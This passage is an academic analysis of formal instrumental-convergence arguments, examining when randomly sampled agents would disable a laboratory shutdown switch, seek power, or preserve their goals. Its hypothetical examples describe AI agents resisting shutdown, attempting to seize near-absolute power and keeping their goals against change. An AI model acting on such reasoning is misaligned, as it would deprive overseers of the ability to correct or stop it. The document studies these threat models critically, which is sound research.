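With three or more acts, evenly matched pairs no longer guarantee that each act is equally likely to be best. Suppose the value of every world comes from the same bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$ (variance is a measure of spread). The expected utility of $A$ then has a bell curve too, with variance

$$\sigma^2\,\lVert P_A\rVert^2=\sigma^2\sum_W P_A(W)^2$$

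The sum is the probability that two independent trials of the act would lead to the same world. It is 1 for an act with a certain result and $0.3^2+0.7^2=0.58$ for leaving the switch alone. Gallow describes an act with a larger sum as leaving less to chance. The value of such an act varies more from one possible agent to another because there is less averaging across worlds. This wider spread makes the act more likely to be either the best or the worst.

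We can calculate the size of the effect for three acts in a grand-world decision. Since no two acts share a world, their expected utilities are independent. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ have variance 1 and let $X$ have variance $v$, all with the same mean. The act with expected utility $X$ is best if $X-Y_1$ and $X-Y_2$ are both positive. Each difference has variance $v+1$, and their covariance is $v$ because both contain $X$, so their correlation is $v/(v+1)$. By a standard formula for two bell-shaped variables with mean 0 and correlation $\rho$, both are positive with probability $1/4+\arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. Hence

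$$P(X\text{ is largest})=\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{v}{v+1}\right)$$

This equals 1/3 when $v=1$ and about 0.30 when $v=1/2$, and it tends to 1/4 as $v$ shrinks. In the laboratory with one job and the option of shutting down, $v$ is 0.58, so leaving the switch alone is best with probability 0.31, whereas it had probability 0 of being uniquely best on the small-world description.

The limit of 1/4 is the lower bound that Proposition 5 gives for three acts. When $v$ is tiny, the act is worth about $\mu$ to almost every agent, so it is best exactly when both rivals are worth less than $\mu$, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2. In general, if an act beats one rival, that is evidence that its own expected utility is high, so it is at least as likely to beat the next. The probability that it beats all $n-1$ rivals is therefore at least $(1/2)^{n-1}$. This reasoning requires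 independent expected utilities, which is why the proposition needs a grand world.

Gallow doubts that the bias has much to do with survival or resources. An agent may be unable to foresee what it will choose after enhancing its intelligence, so enhancement could leave more to chance. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent running could also leave more to chance than shutting it down. Even if a world without humans were more predictable, a plan to eliminate them might not be, because its result would depend on how they responded.

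Suppose there are two jobs again and the agent must pick one in the evening, which gives it four acts. If each world records the chosen job, the condition of the switch and whether the agent ends up off, the probability that the best act is one of the two that disable the switch is 0.549 (0.575 with uniform utilities). The bias favours survival here because disabling the switch removes the uncertainty about a press. Now suppose that an agent left running could affect the laboratory in ten equally likely ways, while being off has only one result. The sum of squared probabilities falls to 0.1 for each act that disables the switch and to $0.3^2+10\times0.07^2=0.139$ for each act that leaves it alone. The probability that disabling is best drops to 0.470, so the bias now works slightly against survival. This supports Gallow's doubt, but it also shows that the direction of the bias can depend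 on how finely we divide the worlds.

### A gap in the proof

Proposition 4 is not quite right as stated. It covers any grand-world decision, but with only two acts the probability is 1/2 by Proposition 3, however much either act leaves to chance. The proof also contains a step that fails. Gallow writes the probability that act $A_1$ is best as

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi(x)\prod_{i=2}^{n}\Phi(k_i x)\,dx,\qquad k_i=\frac{\lVert P_{A_1}\rVert}{\lVert P_{A_i}\rVert}$$

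Here $x$ is how far the expected utility of $A_1$ lies above the mean, in units of its own standard deviation, and $\phi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. $\Phi(k_i x)$ is the probability that act $A_i$ has a lower expected utility than $A_1$. Gallow argues that because $\Phi$ is an increasing function, every factor in the product grows as $A_1$ leaves less to chance. That is true when $x$ is positive, but when $x$ is negative, a larger $k_i$ makes $k_i x$ more negative and the factor shrinks. The journal version contains the same step.

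The repair is to consider $x$ and $-x$ together, which we can do because $\phi$ gives them equal weight. For a positive $x$, write $a_i=\Phi(k_i x)$, which is more than 1/2. The corresponding factor at $-x$ is $1-a_i$, so together the two points contribute

$$\phi(x)\Big[\prod_i a_i+\prod_i(1-a_i)\Big]$$

Increasing one factor $a_j$ changes the bracket at a rate equal to the product of the other $a_i$ minus the product of the other $1-a_i$. With at least two rivals, this rate is positive because every $a_i$ exceeds $1-a_i$, so the gain at $x$ outweighs the loss at $-x$. For example, with two rivals and $x=1$, raising both $k_i$ from 1 to 2 increases the bracket from 0.733 to 0.956, although the term for $x=-1$ falls from 0.025 to 0.0005.

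With only one rival, the bracket is $a+(1-a)=1$ for every $k$, so nothing changes. Proposition 4 is therefore true for three or more acts, and the repaired proof shows why two are not enough.

### How much should the act matter?

Gallow argues that we should use grand worlds because real agents face grand-world decisions. Suppose an agent most wants to calculate digits of pi but could pause to use humanity's atoms for its own ends. If we want to know how likely it is to disempower humanity, we shouldn't assume away the possibility that it would rather not interrupt its calculations. This is a persuasive reason to let worlds record acts and their immediate effects. Small-world models, which he finds in much of the formal literature, exclude such preferences without an argument that they are unlikely.

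But the four conditions do much more than allow such preferences. They make the value of "catalogued, switch intact" independent of the value of "catalogued, switch disabled". Under continuous, independent draws, an agent that cares only about how many digits of pi it calculates has zero probability, because it values all worlds with the same number of digits equally. The conditions therefore exclude the kind of agent people usually have in mind when they discuss instrumental convergence.

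Readers of the draft made a similar objection. They argued that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, so correlated utilities would be more realistic. Gallow regards independent draws as a natural way to represent ignorance about an agent's desires, and in the discussion he asked critics what distribution they would use instead.

One answer is to add a correlation $r$ between the utilities of the same result reached in different ways. At $r=0$ the utilities are independent, as Gallow assumes. At $r=1$ the agent doesn't care how the result came about, so we are back to the small-world description. In between, we can think of $r$ as the share of the variation in utility that comes from the result itself. The table assumes that utilities are normally distributed and that the utilities of different results are independent.

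| Correlation $r$ | Leaving the switch alone is best (one job, with the option of shutting down) | Disabling the switch is best (two jobs, without that option) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.549 |
| 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.569 |
| 0.9 | 0.156 | 0.621 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

Proposition 3 holds in every row, because correlated bell curves are still symmetric under reflection. Proposition 5 fails when $r$ is greater than 0.58, because the probability of leaving the switch alone then falls below the proposition's minimum of 1/4 for three acts. An agent can therefore care about its acts in principle and still behave almost like one that doesn't. The choice between small and grand worlds matters less than the assumption about $r$, and letting the worlds record acts does not determine $r$.

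Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power as such. He concedes that if an aversion can be arbitrarily strong, there is no goal that agents are certain to pursue. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think it as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. Agents in general might then still be more likely than not to choose the option that gives them more power, though he leaves a full treatment for another paper.

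This suggestion works if the more powerful option offers everything the other does and more. Its results are then never worse, so an attitude that is equally likely to favour either option leaves it at least as likely as not to be chosen. Otherwise the suggestion can fail. Suppose that, judged by results alone, disabling the switch is better by 0.5 for two-thirds of possible agents and worse by 1 for the rest. Suppose also that each agent is equally likely to like or dislike disabling it, and that this attitude adds or subtracts 0.75. Agents in the first group then disable the switch only if they like doing so, and agents in the second group never do, so the probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The unbiased attitude reverses the bias because its effect depends on how much better an option is, as well as on how often it is better.

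### Where are the resources?

A critic in the discussion also objected that the model contains nothing like acquiring resources or improving technology. Gallow replied that he wanted results about every decision, not a model of one. The critic answered that Proposition 3 compares single courses of action, whereas the claim at issue is about kinds of action. Every course of action that begins with better technology could be evenly matched with every course that doesn't, and the best course overall could still usually begin with better technology.

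The critic is right about this, even for one-off choices. Suppose the result of every act is certain, and that ten acts are available with an upgrade and two without it. On Gallow's own assumptions, with the desirability of every world drawn from the same bell curve, each of the twelve acts is best with probability 1/12, so the best act includes the upgrade with probability 10/12. Gallow concludes that random desires give no better than even odds that an agent will make choices that promote its survival or gather resources. Proposition 3 supports this for any single act, but not for all the acts of a given kind taken together. In decisions with several stages, he does find a bias towards having more choices, though he distinguishes it from a bias towards power.

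The critic's example keeps the number of actions fixed. An agent makes small changes to a long list of numbers that describes the world, and it can first improve its technology so that each change is ten times as large. In a one-step version, the agent turns a dial that starts at 0. It can reach −1 or 1 without the upgrade, and −10 or 10 with it. All four acts have certain results, so none leaves less to chance than another. If the utilities of the results are independent draws from the same distribution, the best act includes the upgrade with probability 1/2.

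Suppose instead that −1 and 1 are so close together that the agent values them equally, while the other two settings are far enough away to have independent values. The agent then has three distinct values to compare, two of which require the upgrade, so the probability rises to 2/3. If the values are normally distributed and those of −1 and 1 have a correlation of 0.9, the probability is about 0.62. The upgrade is useful because it lets the agent reach results that differ more from one another. Assuming independence hides this advantage because it treats neighbouring settings as no more alike than distant ones. The complaints about independence and resources are therefore closely connected.

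Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. The dial example suggests that even a general pattern in those desires would matter, since its bias comes from assuming that the agent values similar settings similarly. This is a much weaker assumption than saying which settings the agent likes. But it yields a bias towards the upgrade only if the agent sees the same similarities as the modeller and doesn't dislike upgrading enough to outweigh the wider choice of settings.

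## Choices over time in decision trees

Most of the value of an upgrade lies in what the agent can do afterwards. A model with a single choice can represent this only by treating each whole course of action as one option. Tarsney uses decision trees to keep the stages separate. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability, and every path ends in a final outcome. Utilities attach to the final outcomes and can follow any pattern, so the agent need not add up rewards along the way, unlike the agent in Turner and colleagues' model.

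### What a subtree makes available

A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node it might reach, and it can include randomising. Each strategy produces a lottery over final outcomes. Tarsney describes a subtree, meaning everything that follows a given branch, by the set of lotteries the agent could obtain there. An expected-utility maximiser takes the branch whose set contains the lottery it values most. (Tarsney assumes finite trees and finitely many outcomes, so there always is one.)

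The coarse description of the laboratory has three outcomes, so we can picture the possible lotteries as points in a triangle with "catalogued", "translated" and "off" at its corners. If the agent disables the switch, it can reach any point on the edge between the two jobs. If it leaves the switch alone, it can reach any point on a shorter line parallel to that edge, 30 per cent of the way towards "off". Immediate shutdown leads only to the "off" corner.

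A relation that ranks subtrees is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two subtrees, is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the other. The relation is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked subtree, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Random agents break ties at random. Each condition must hold for every distribution of utilities that Tarsney's definition of a random agent allows, including lopsided ones.

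### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney takes power to be the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries and defines "wider" in four ways.

| Relation | One subtree gives more power than another if | Convergence, according to Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all of the other's lotteries and some more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | all of the other's lotteries lie inside its set, away from the boundary | Absolute |
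| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the other's outcomes | Weak, not strict |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the other's outcomes | Strict, not absolute |

Proposition 1 covers cases where one set of reachable lotteries includes the other. Suppose that after disabling the switch the agent could do either job or shut itself down, so that it can reach the whole triangle. Disabling the switch is then at least as good as immediate shutdown, because the agent can still shut itself down. For any lottery outside the smaller set, some utility function rates it above everything in that set, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. Agents who strictly prefer the larger set therefore have positive probability. In this example, agents who like one of the jobs best disable the switch, and agents who like being off best are indifferent. Ignoring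 ties between outcomes, the probability of disabling is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6.

Interiority rules out such ties (Proposition 2). Suppose the alternative is to let the operators decide by lot, with a 30 per cent chance of being off and 35 per cent for each job. This lottery lies inside the triangle, so unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes, it can do better by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will even accept some risk to get the wider choice. An agent that assigns utility 1 to cataloguing, 0.4 to translating and 0 to being off values the operators' lottery at 0.49, so it would accept up to a 51 per cent chance of ending up off in exchange for a free choice otherwise.

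Tarsney suggests that these two results cover several familiar claims. Survival gives at least as much power as destruction if the agent could reproduce the effects of its destruction by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This argument needs care when someone has predicted the agent's choice. Money and computing power can help with almost any end. Each of these claims involves some idealisation. For example, a running agent that does nothing may still alarm its operators, so its inaction need not have the same effects as its destruction.

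Gallow warns that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is obviously worth having, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney's definitions don't mention the agent's ends, which makes them better suited to prediction. But inclusion and interiority apply only when the agent gives nothing up, and Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely if ever meet that condition.

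The permuted relations are meant to cover choices that do involve giving something up, since power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose one branch leads to a lottery P, with a 1/2 chance of "catalogued", 1/3 of "translated" and 1/6 of "off". The other lets the agent choose between a lottery with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 (in the same order) and another with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping "catalogued" and "translated" turns P into the first of these, so the second branch gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet an agent that prefers cataloguing to translating takes P, and one with the opposite preference takes the other branch. The agent is equally likely to take either branch, so permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent.

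Permuted interiority rules out this case by putting the relabelled copy inside the larger set. Suppose the first branch gives an 80 per cent chance of "catalogued" and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other two outcomes. In the second branch, the agent can choose to be off for certain, or to have a 70 per cent chance of being off and a 30 per cent chance of whichever job it likes. Swapping "catalogued" and "off" moves the first branch's lottery to the middle of the second branch's set. If the outcomes' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the second branch is better with probability 41/72, or about 0.57. An agent that values only cataloguing would still do better with the first branch, which gives it 0.8, than with the second, which gives it at most 0.3.

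The proof of Proposition 4 compares the smaller set, its relabelled copy and the larger set. Tarsney argues that a random agent is as likely to prefer the smaller set to the copy as the reverse. An agent that prefers the copy to the smaller set also prefers the larger set to the smaller set, because the larger set contains the copy. An agent that is indifferent between the smaller set and the copy strictly prefers the larger set, because the agent can improve on anything in that set's interior. Agents with slightly different utilities still prefer the larger set, even if they like the smaller set a little more than the copy, so a random agent is more likely to prefer the larger set to the smaller one than the reverse.

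### Relabelling in pairs

Propositions 3 and 4 rely on the claim that a set of lotteries and any relabelled copy of it are evenly matched. That is true if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can fail otherwise. Let Q be the lottery with chances of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which is P with each chance moved along one place. Suppose the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one valued at 1. The agent prefers P if it values cataloguing and Q if it values translating or being off, so it chooses Q with probability 2/3, even though P and Q give equal power by permuted inclusion.

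Shifting the chances by one more place gives a third lottery, R, with chances of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The same agent prefers R to Q, and P to R, each with probability 2/3. This is the pattern of Condorcet's voting paradox, where a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The distribution leaves gaps, which Tarsney's conditions forbid, but we can fill them with as little probability as we like, so the problem remains. The problem also affects Proposition 4, because the agent will still usually choose Q if we surround P with a small set of similar lotteries.

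Both propositions are true if we allow only relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs. Such a relabelling exchanges the set with its copy, so every agent that prefers one has an equally probable partner that prefers the other. The theorem of Turner and colleagues includes the same restriction, and all the other examples of permuted relations given here satisfy it.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

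None of the four relations ranks the laboratory's original options. Disabling the switch lets the agent make either job certain, while leaving it alone lets the agent make nothing certain, so no relabelling puts the first set inside the second. Nor does any relabelling put the second inside the first, because leaving the switch alone always carries some chance of being off and can give all three outcomes a positive probability at once. Yet a random agent disables the switch with probability 2/3 under every distribution that Tarsney allows. Tarsney notes that relations weaker than permuted interiority can also be strictly convergent, and such relations could cover this choice.

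Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of all subtrees is weakly convergent throughout and strictly convergent wherever it puts one subtree above another. The proof uses two subtrees. When there are three outcomes, the agent in the first subtree rules out one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other two. In the second, the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

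We can scale the agent's utilities so that its best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and the middle one $m$. The first subtree is then worth $(1+m)/2$ and the second $(3+m)/5$, so the first is better if $m$ is greater than 1/3. Tarsney's "easy to please" agent has $m=1$ and gets 1 from the first subtree but only 0.8 from the second. The "hard to please" agent has $m=0$ and gets 0.5 from the first but 0.6 from the second. If utilities are independent and uniform, $m$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a random agent chooses the first subtree with probability 2/3. But other distributions that meet Tarsney's conditions can bring this probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like, so the ranking will be wrong for some distributions whichever subtree it favours.

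Excluding lopsided distributions, as Gallow does, settles this example, because the first subtree is never the less likely choice if $m$ is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. But it doesn't restore a complete ranking, because other examples remain unsettled. Suppose one subtree lets the agent either rule out an outcome, as before, or raise one outcome's chance to 2/3 and leave the others at 1/6 each. A rival subtree lets it assign chances of 60, 35 and 5 per cent to the three outcomes in any order.

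| Utilities of the best, middle and worst outcomes | First subtree | Rival subtree |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

A population split equally between the first and third rows prefers the first subtree, while one made up entirely of the second row prefers the other. Neither population is lopsided, so even if we assume that goals are no more likely to be hard to satisfy than easy, we still need to know how an agent's intermediate preferences are distributed.

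### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney argues that incomplete rankings matter less for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better than absolute power. Inclusion and permuted inclusion rank it above every other position. Interiority and its permuted version rank it above any position in which there is no outcome the agent can be certain to avoid. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries available, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

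This argument has an important qualification, which Tarsney states: an agent may decline power if its prospects are already good or if the attempt is costly. He leaves the numbers to later work, but a simple case shows how much they can vary. Suppose an agent can safely do any of $k$ jobs. Alternatively, it can attempt to gain control over an enormous number of outcomes, with a probability $q$ of success, and it will be off if it fails. Let utilities be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. There are so many outcomes that the best is worth almost exactly 1, so if being off is worth $x$, the attempt is worth $q+(1-q)x$. Averaging over $x$, the probability that this exceeds the value of every job is

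$$\frac{1+q+q^2+\dots+q^k}{k+1}$$

With two safe jobs and an even chance of success, the attempt is best with probability 0.58. With nine safe jobs, that falls to 0.20, because an agent with nine jobs to choose from will usually find one it likes nearly as much as anything in the world. Raising the chance of success to 90 per cent, still with nine jobs, increases the probability to 0.65.

But that depends on how utilities are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and there are a million outcomes, the best of them is usually far better than the best of nine jobs. The attempt with an even chance of success is then the best choice with probability nearly 0.9, instead of 0.20. So the prospect of near-absolute power makes prediction easier only if we know roughly how much better the best outcomes are than those the agent can reach safely.

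Tarsney contrasts an agent that could dominate the world with one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power can rule out a quiet private life. The results may predict little in the second kind of world. Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. If a group of friends all want mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, then each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects power to be partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he hasn't yet proved when seeking it means disempowering others.

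According to Thorstad, an agent that sees human disempowerment as bad would have to give that harm far too little weight, or value some attainable result enough to outweigh it, before making a catastrophic attempt. Tarsney assumes neither, because he considers what power makes available but not what the agent has to do to get power.

### Waiting and Russian roulette

In a game called "Take or Wait", Gallow finds a bias towards having more choices later. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent knows what they are, and its desires for the ten possible results are independent draws from the same bell curve. It takes the first prize only if that is its favourite, so it waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

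As with the upgrade, this is compatible with Gallow's finding that any two single acts are evenly matched. Waiting on the first day is the first step of nine courses of action, and the first prize has to be better than all nine for the agent to take it.

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of agent. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if departing from the plan would later serve its preferences better. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what it will choose at each later stage and taking that as given. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute chooser.

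Allais's ticket-holders plan to take the chance of $2,500 in the second of his choices, where tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Suppose they then learn that the ticket is one of the first 34. They must now choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, and some of them would rather have the certain money. A resolute chooser still takes the gamble, as planned, while a sophisticated chooser foresees the change of mind and allows for it when planning.

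An expected-utility maximiser doesn't face this conflict if its utilities stay the same and nobody has predicted its choices. The best plan at the start remains the best at every later stage, so resolute and sophisticated choosers behave alike. Tarsney's agents are of this kind, since he assumes they are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility.

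The option that leaves an agent with more choices can also be the one more likely to kill it. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is much more likely to play.

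If the game lasts at most two rounds, it can end in five ways: safe at once, dead in the first round, safe after one round, dead in the second, or alive after both. If the utilities of these outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the agent takes the safe option first with probability 0.36. As the number of rounds increases, this probability levels off at roughly a quarter rather than falling towards zero, because all the other plans share the risk of dying in the first round, and playing on adds more risk.

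Gallow says that a sophisticated agent is more likely to begin with the safe option than a resolute agent is. The difference seems to come from his assumption that the resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan, which would make its probability of beginning with the safe option 1/3 for two rounds. With fixed desires, this probability should be 0.36 for both kinds of agent.

The bias towards roulette also depends on how we describe the outcomes and draw the utilities. If the outcomes record only whether the agent ends up alive, it plays only if it prefers being dead, which has probability 1/2. If they record all five endings, and three chosen at random are worth 1 and the other two 0, the safe option comes first with probability 0.55. Tarsney's relations don't rank the two branches, since one offers only a certainty and the other offers no certainties.

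### When outcomes record the first move

Tarsney's outcomes can be as detailed as we like, so they can record the agent's first action. If they do, two different branches never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer every lottery that the other does, as plain inclusion requires. Interiority fails for the same reason.

Permuted inclusion can still hold. Suppose the agent can either accept shutdown at once or disable the switch and then choose between cataloguing, translating and shutting itself down. "Shut down at once" and "shut itself down later" are now different outcomes. If we swap them, the single lottery on the first branch becomes one of the lotteries on the second. With four outcomes and no ties, the agent disables the switch with probability 3/4.

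Recording the first action makes permuted inclusion better behaved. The problem with P and Q arose because both lotteries involved the same three outcomes. If the branches share no outcomes, the relabelling can always swap each outcome on the smaller branch with its counterpart on the larger one.

The relation also becomes strictly convergent. Consider an agent that values the best lottery on the larger branch more than anything in the copy of the smaller branch, and gives every outcome on the smaller branch the same utility, somewhere between the value of that lottery and the highest value in the copy. This agent prefers the larger branch, even though it prefers the smaller branch to the copy. Agents with similar utilities make the same choice, which makes the relation strict, as in the proof of Proposition 4. There were no such agents in the case with even odds, because any agent that preferred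 P to its copy also preferred P to the whole of the other branch.

Whether permuted interiority can hold depends on what "interior" means. Tarsney's definition requires a lottery to have room around it in every direction. If this includes every direction in the space of all lotteries, the relation never holds between branches with no shared outcomes, because neither branch contains lotteries that give any probability to the other's outcomes. But Tarsney seems to use the word differently in an appendix example that compares a choice between two outcomes with an even chance of two others. The example treats the midpoint of the line between the first two outcomes as interior, although with four outcomes that midpoint has room around it only along the line.

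Proposition 4 is false in general on the narrower reading, on which a lottery needs room only within the part of the space that the branch can reach. In the example with P, suppose the other branch offers a choice between chances of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The copy of P then lies strictly between the ends of the line joining these two lotteries, but the agent still takes P whenever it prefers cataloguing to translating, so the odds remain even. The proposition therefore needs the broader reading, together with relabelling in pairs. The appendix uses its example only to show that convergence isn't absolute, and the example with the 80 per cent chance of cataloguing shows this on the broader reading too.

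Recording the condition of the switch does weaken the prediction for the laboratory's original choice. The five outcomes are then off and each of the two jobs with the switch disabled or intact. If only one of the five is worth anything to the agent, it disables the switch with probability 2/5. If all but one are worth 1, the probability is 3/5. On the coarse description it was 2/3 for every distribution, but now we can't say which option is more likely without knowing more about the agent's goals.

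Even if agents are as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, as Tarsney suggests, the prediction still doesn't follow, because neither branch contains a full copy of the other. Even with absolute power, an agent that has seized power can't bring about an outcome in which it never did so, so absolute power won't tempt an agent that cares enough about that outcome.

A 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), shows how much can follow from leaving such preferences out. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. The agent ranks lotteries over whole histories and chooses by working backwards from what it expects to do later. Thornley also assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button.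 Together with some standard conditions on preference, these assumptions imply that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed to its prospects with the button pressed.

This theorem involves no randomness, so it avoids the arguments about how to sample an agent's goals. But its indifference assumption removes the information that recording the first action adds. The laboratory's second agent, which values cataloguing less if it has disabled the switch, violates the assumption and leaves the switch alone. Thorstad points out that some natural responses to Thornley's theorem also reject this assumption.

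### Keeping one's goals

Of the convergent means on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds most support for preserving one's goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between results $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. If it cares only about the result, it will keep its desires when it prefers $b$ and be indifferent when it prefers $a$. If it is equally likely to prefer either result and breaks ties at random, it keeps its desires with probability 3/4.

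The bias persists when the agent can also care about whether it has changed. Changing its desires leads to one possible result, getting $a$ with new desires, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two, getting $a$ or $b$ with its old ones. If the utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow thinks the same mechanism will operate in many other decisions, and adds that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

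The effect arises, as in "Take or Wait", because changing its desires leaves the agent with fewer results to choose from. It disappears if a change doesn't narrow the choice. If the agent could decide which new desires to adopt, one set leading to $a$ and the other to $b$, there would be two results on each side and the odds would be even. The odds would also be even if it could adopt new desires but bind itself to choose $b$. Gallow also describes an agent that can pursue its goal only by changing it. Its only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing the left button gives it the goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right one restores the original goal.

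Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is about taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is about choosing ends for good reasons. An agent that gives up a goal stops pursuing it, but by then it is no longer the agent's goal, so the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. They claim only that abandoning a goal need not be instrumentally irrational, and don't predict that AI agents will do so.

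Their argument is easier to accept if we think of means-end rationality as what philosophers call a wide-scope requirement, which is a requirement either to take the means or to give up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses an objection to such requirements. If someone can give up neither an end nor the belief that achieving it requires killing a rival, the requirement seems to imply that they ought to intend to kill the rival.

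The obvious objection to Southan and colleagues, which they call the delay objection, is that the agent makes its mistake when it decides to give up its goal. A critic on the online forum LessWrong developed it with an example adapted from their paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. If she decides not to press it, she knowingly passes up something she needs to achieve a goal she still has. Southan and colleagues answer that this would normally be irrational, but not when the missing means is the goal itself, because Marian fails only after she has stopped wanting a blue wall. The critic replies that means-rationality concerns whether Marian takes the necessary means, not whether she later fails by her own standards.

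The critic's position follows if Marian maximises expected utility and assigns utilities to the final state of the wall. Suppose she assigns 1 to a blue wall and 0 to an unfinished one, and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if she presses the button. Her expected utility is then 0.9 if she presses and 0 if she doesn't. What she will want tomorrow affects these values only by affecting what she does.

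In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan suggests that an agent could instead evaluate the future by its current goal but regard failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has that goal. If outcomes record whether Marian still wants the wall blue, we can also represent this attitude, by giving 1 to every outcome in which she has lost the goal. But not pressing the button then scores 1 and pressing it scores only 0.9, so Marian should get rid of her goal. Another commenter makes the similar point that an agent that judges each future state by whatever goal it has at the time would want to switch to goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan answers that the paper's argument isn't about any particular utility function and doesn't depend on what would satisfy the agent most.

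That answer protects the argument but limits what we can conclude from it about expected-utility maximisers, which always have a particular utility function. Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect AI agents to preserve their goals. One commenter suggests that people will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that don't. Southan finds this plausible but notes that it assumes more about the agent than the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to.

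Gallow's figure of more than one half doesn't depend on who is right about Marian. Some of his random agents would hate to lose their present desires, some would welcome it and some would hardly mind. On average they have no attachment to their goals, but they still tend to keep them in his example, because keeping them leaves one more result to choose from.

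## When states depend on acts

In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent's earlier choices can affect which chance events it faces, but its later choices can't affect the probabilities of those events. Savage's tables are more restrictive because they require state-act independence, meaning that each state of nature has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. Many results about random agents don't need this condition, but a well-known argument that agents will seek information needs something close to it.

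### Three kinds of independence

State-act independence concerns the agent's beliefs. For every state of nature $S$ and any two acts $A$ and $B$, it requires that $P_A(S)=P_B(S)$.

State-independent utility requires the agent to desire a given consequence equally in every state. An agent violates this condition if it minds finishing its work only when the operators object, even if nothing it does affects what the operators want.

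Gallow's assumption that random utilities are independent concerns our uncertainty about the agent. As we saw, it fails if agents that like cataloguing with the switch intact usually also like it with the switch disabled. Yet each of those agents may satisfy both of the other conditions. Savage's theory makes no such assumption, because it describes one agent at a time.

### Better in every column, worse overall

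Suppose the agent values running all night at 10 and being stopped at 0, and disabling the switch subtracts 1 from either value. The operators can also cut the power, so the agent may be stopped even if it disables the switch.

| | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | −1 | 9 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 10 |

Leaving the switch alone is better by 1 in both columns, so it would have the higher expected utility if the columns had the same probabilities under both acts. But the chance of being stopped is 0.6 if the agent leaves the switch alone and only 0.05 if it disables the switch. The expected utility of disabling the switch is therefore 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 9 = 8.5, while that of leaving it alone is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

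The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the same mistake with a student who decides not to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, but he overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

As we saw, being off is a consequence, not a state of nature. We can repair the table by using columns that specify what would happen under each act:

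| | Stopped either way (0.05) | Stopped only if it leaves the switch alone (0.55) | Not stopped either way (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The expected utilities are still 8.5 and 4, but the probabilities of the columns no longer depend on the act.

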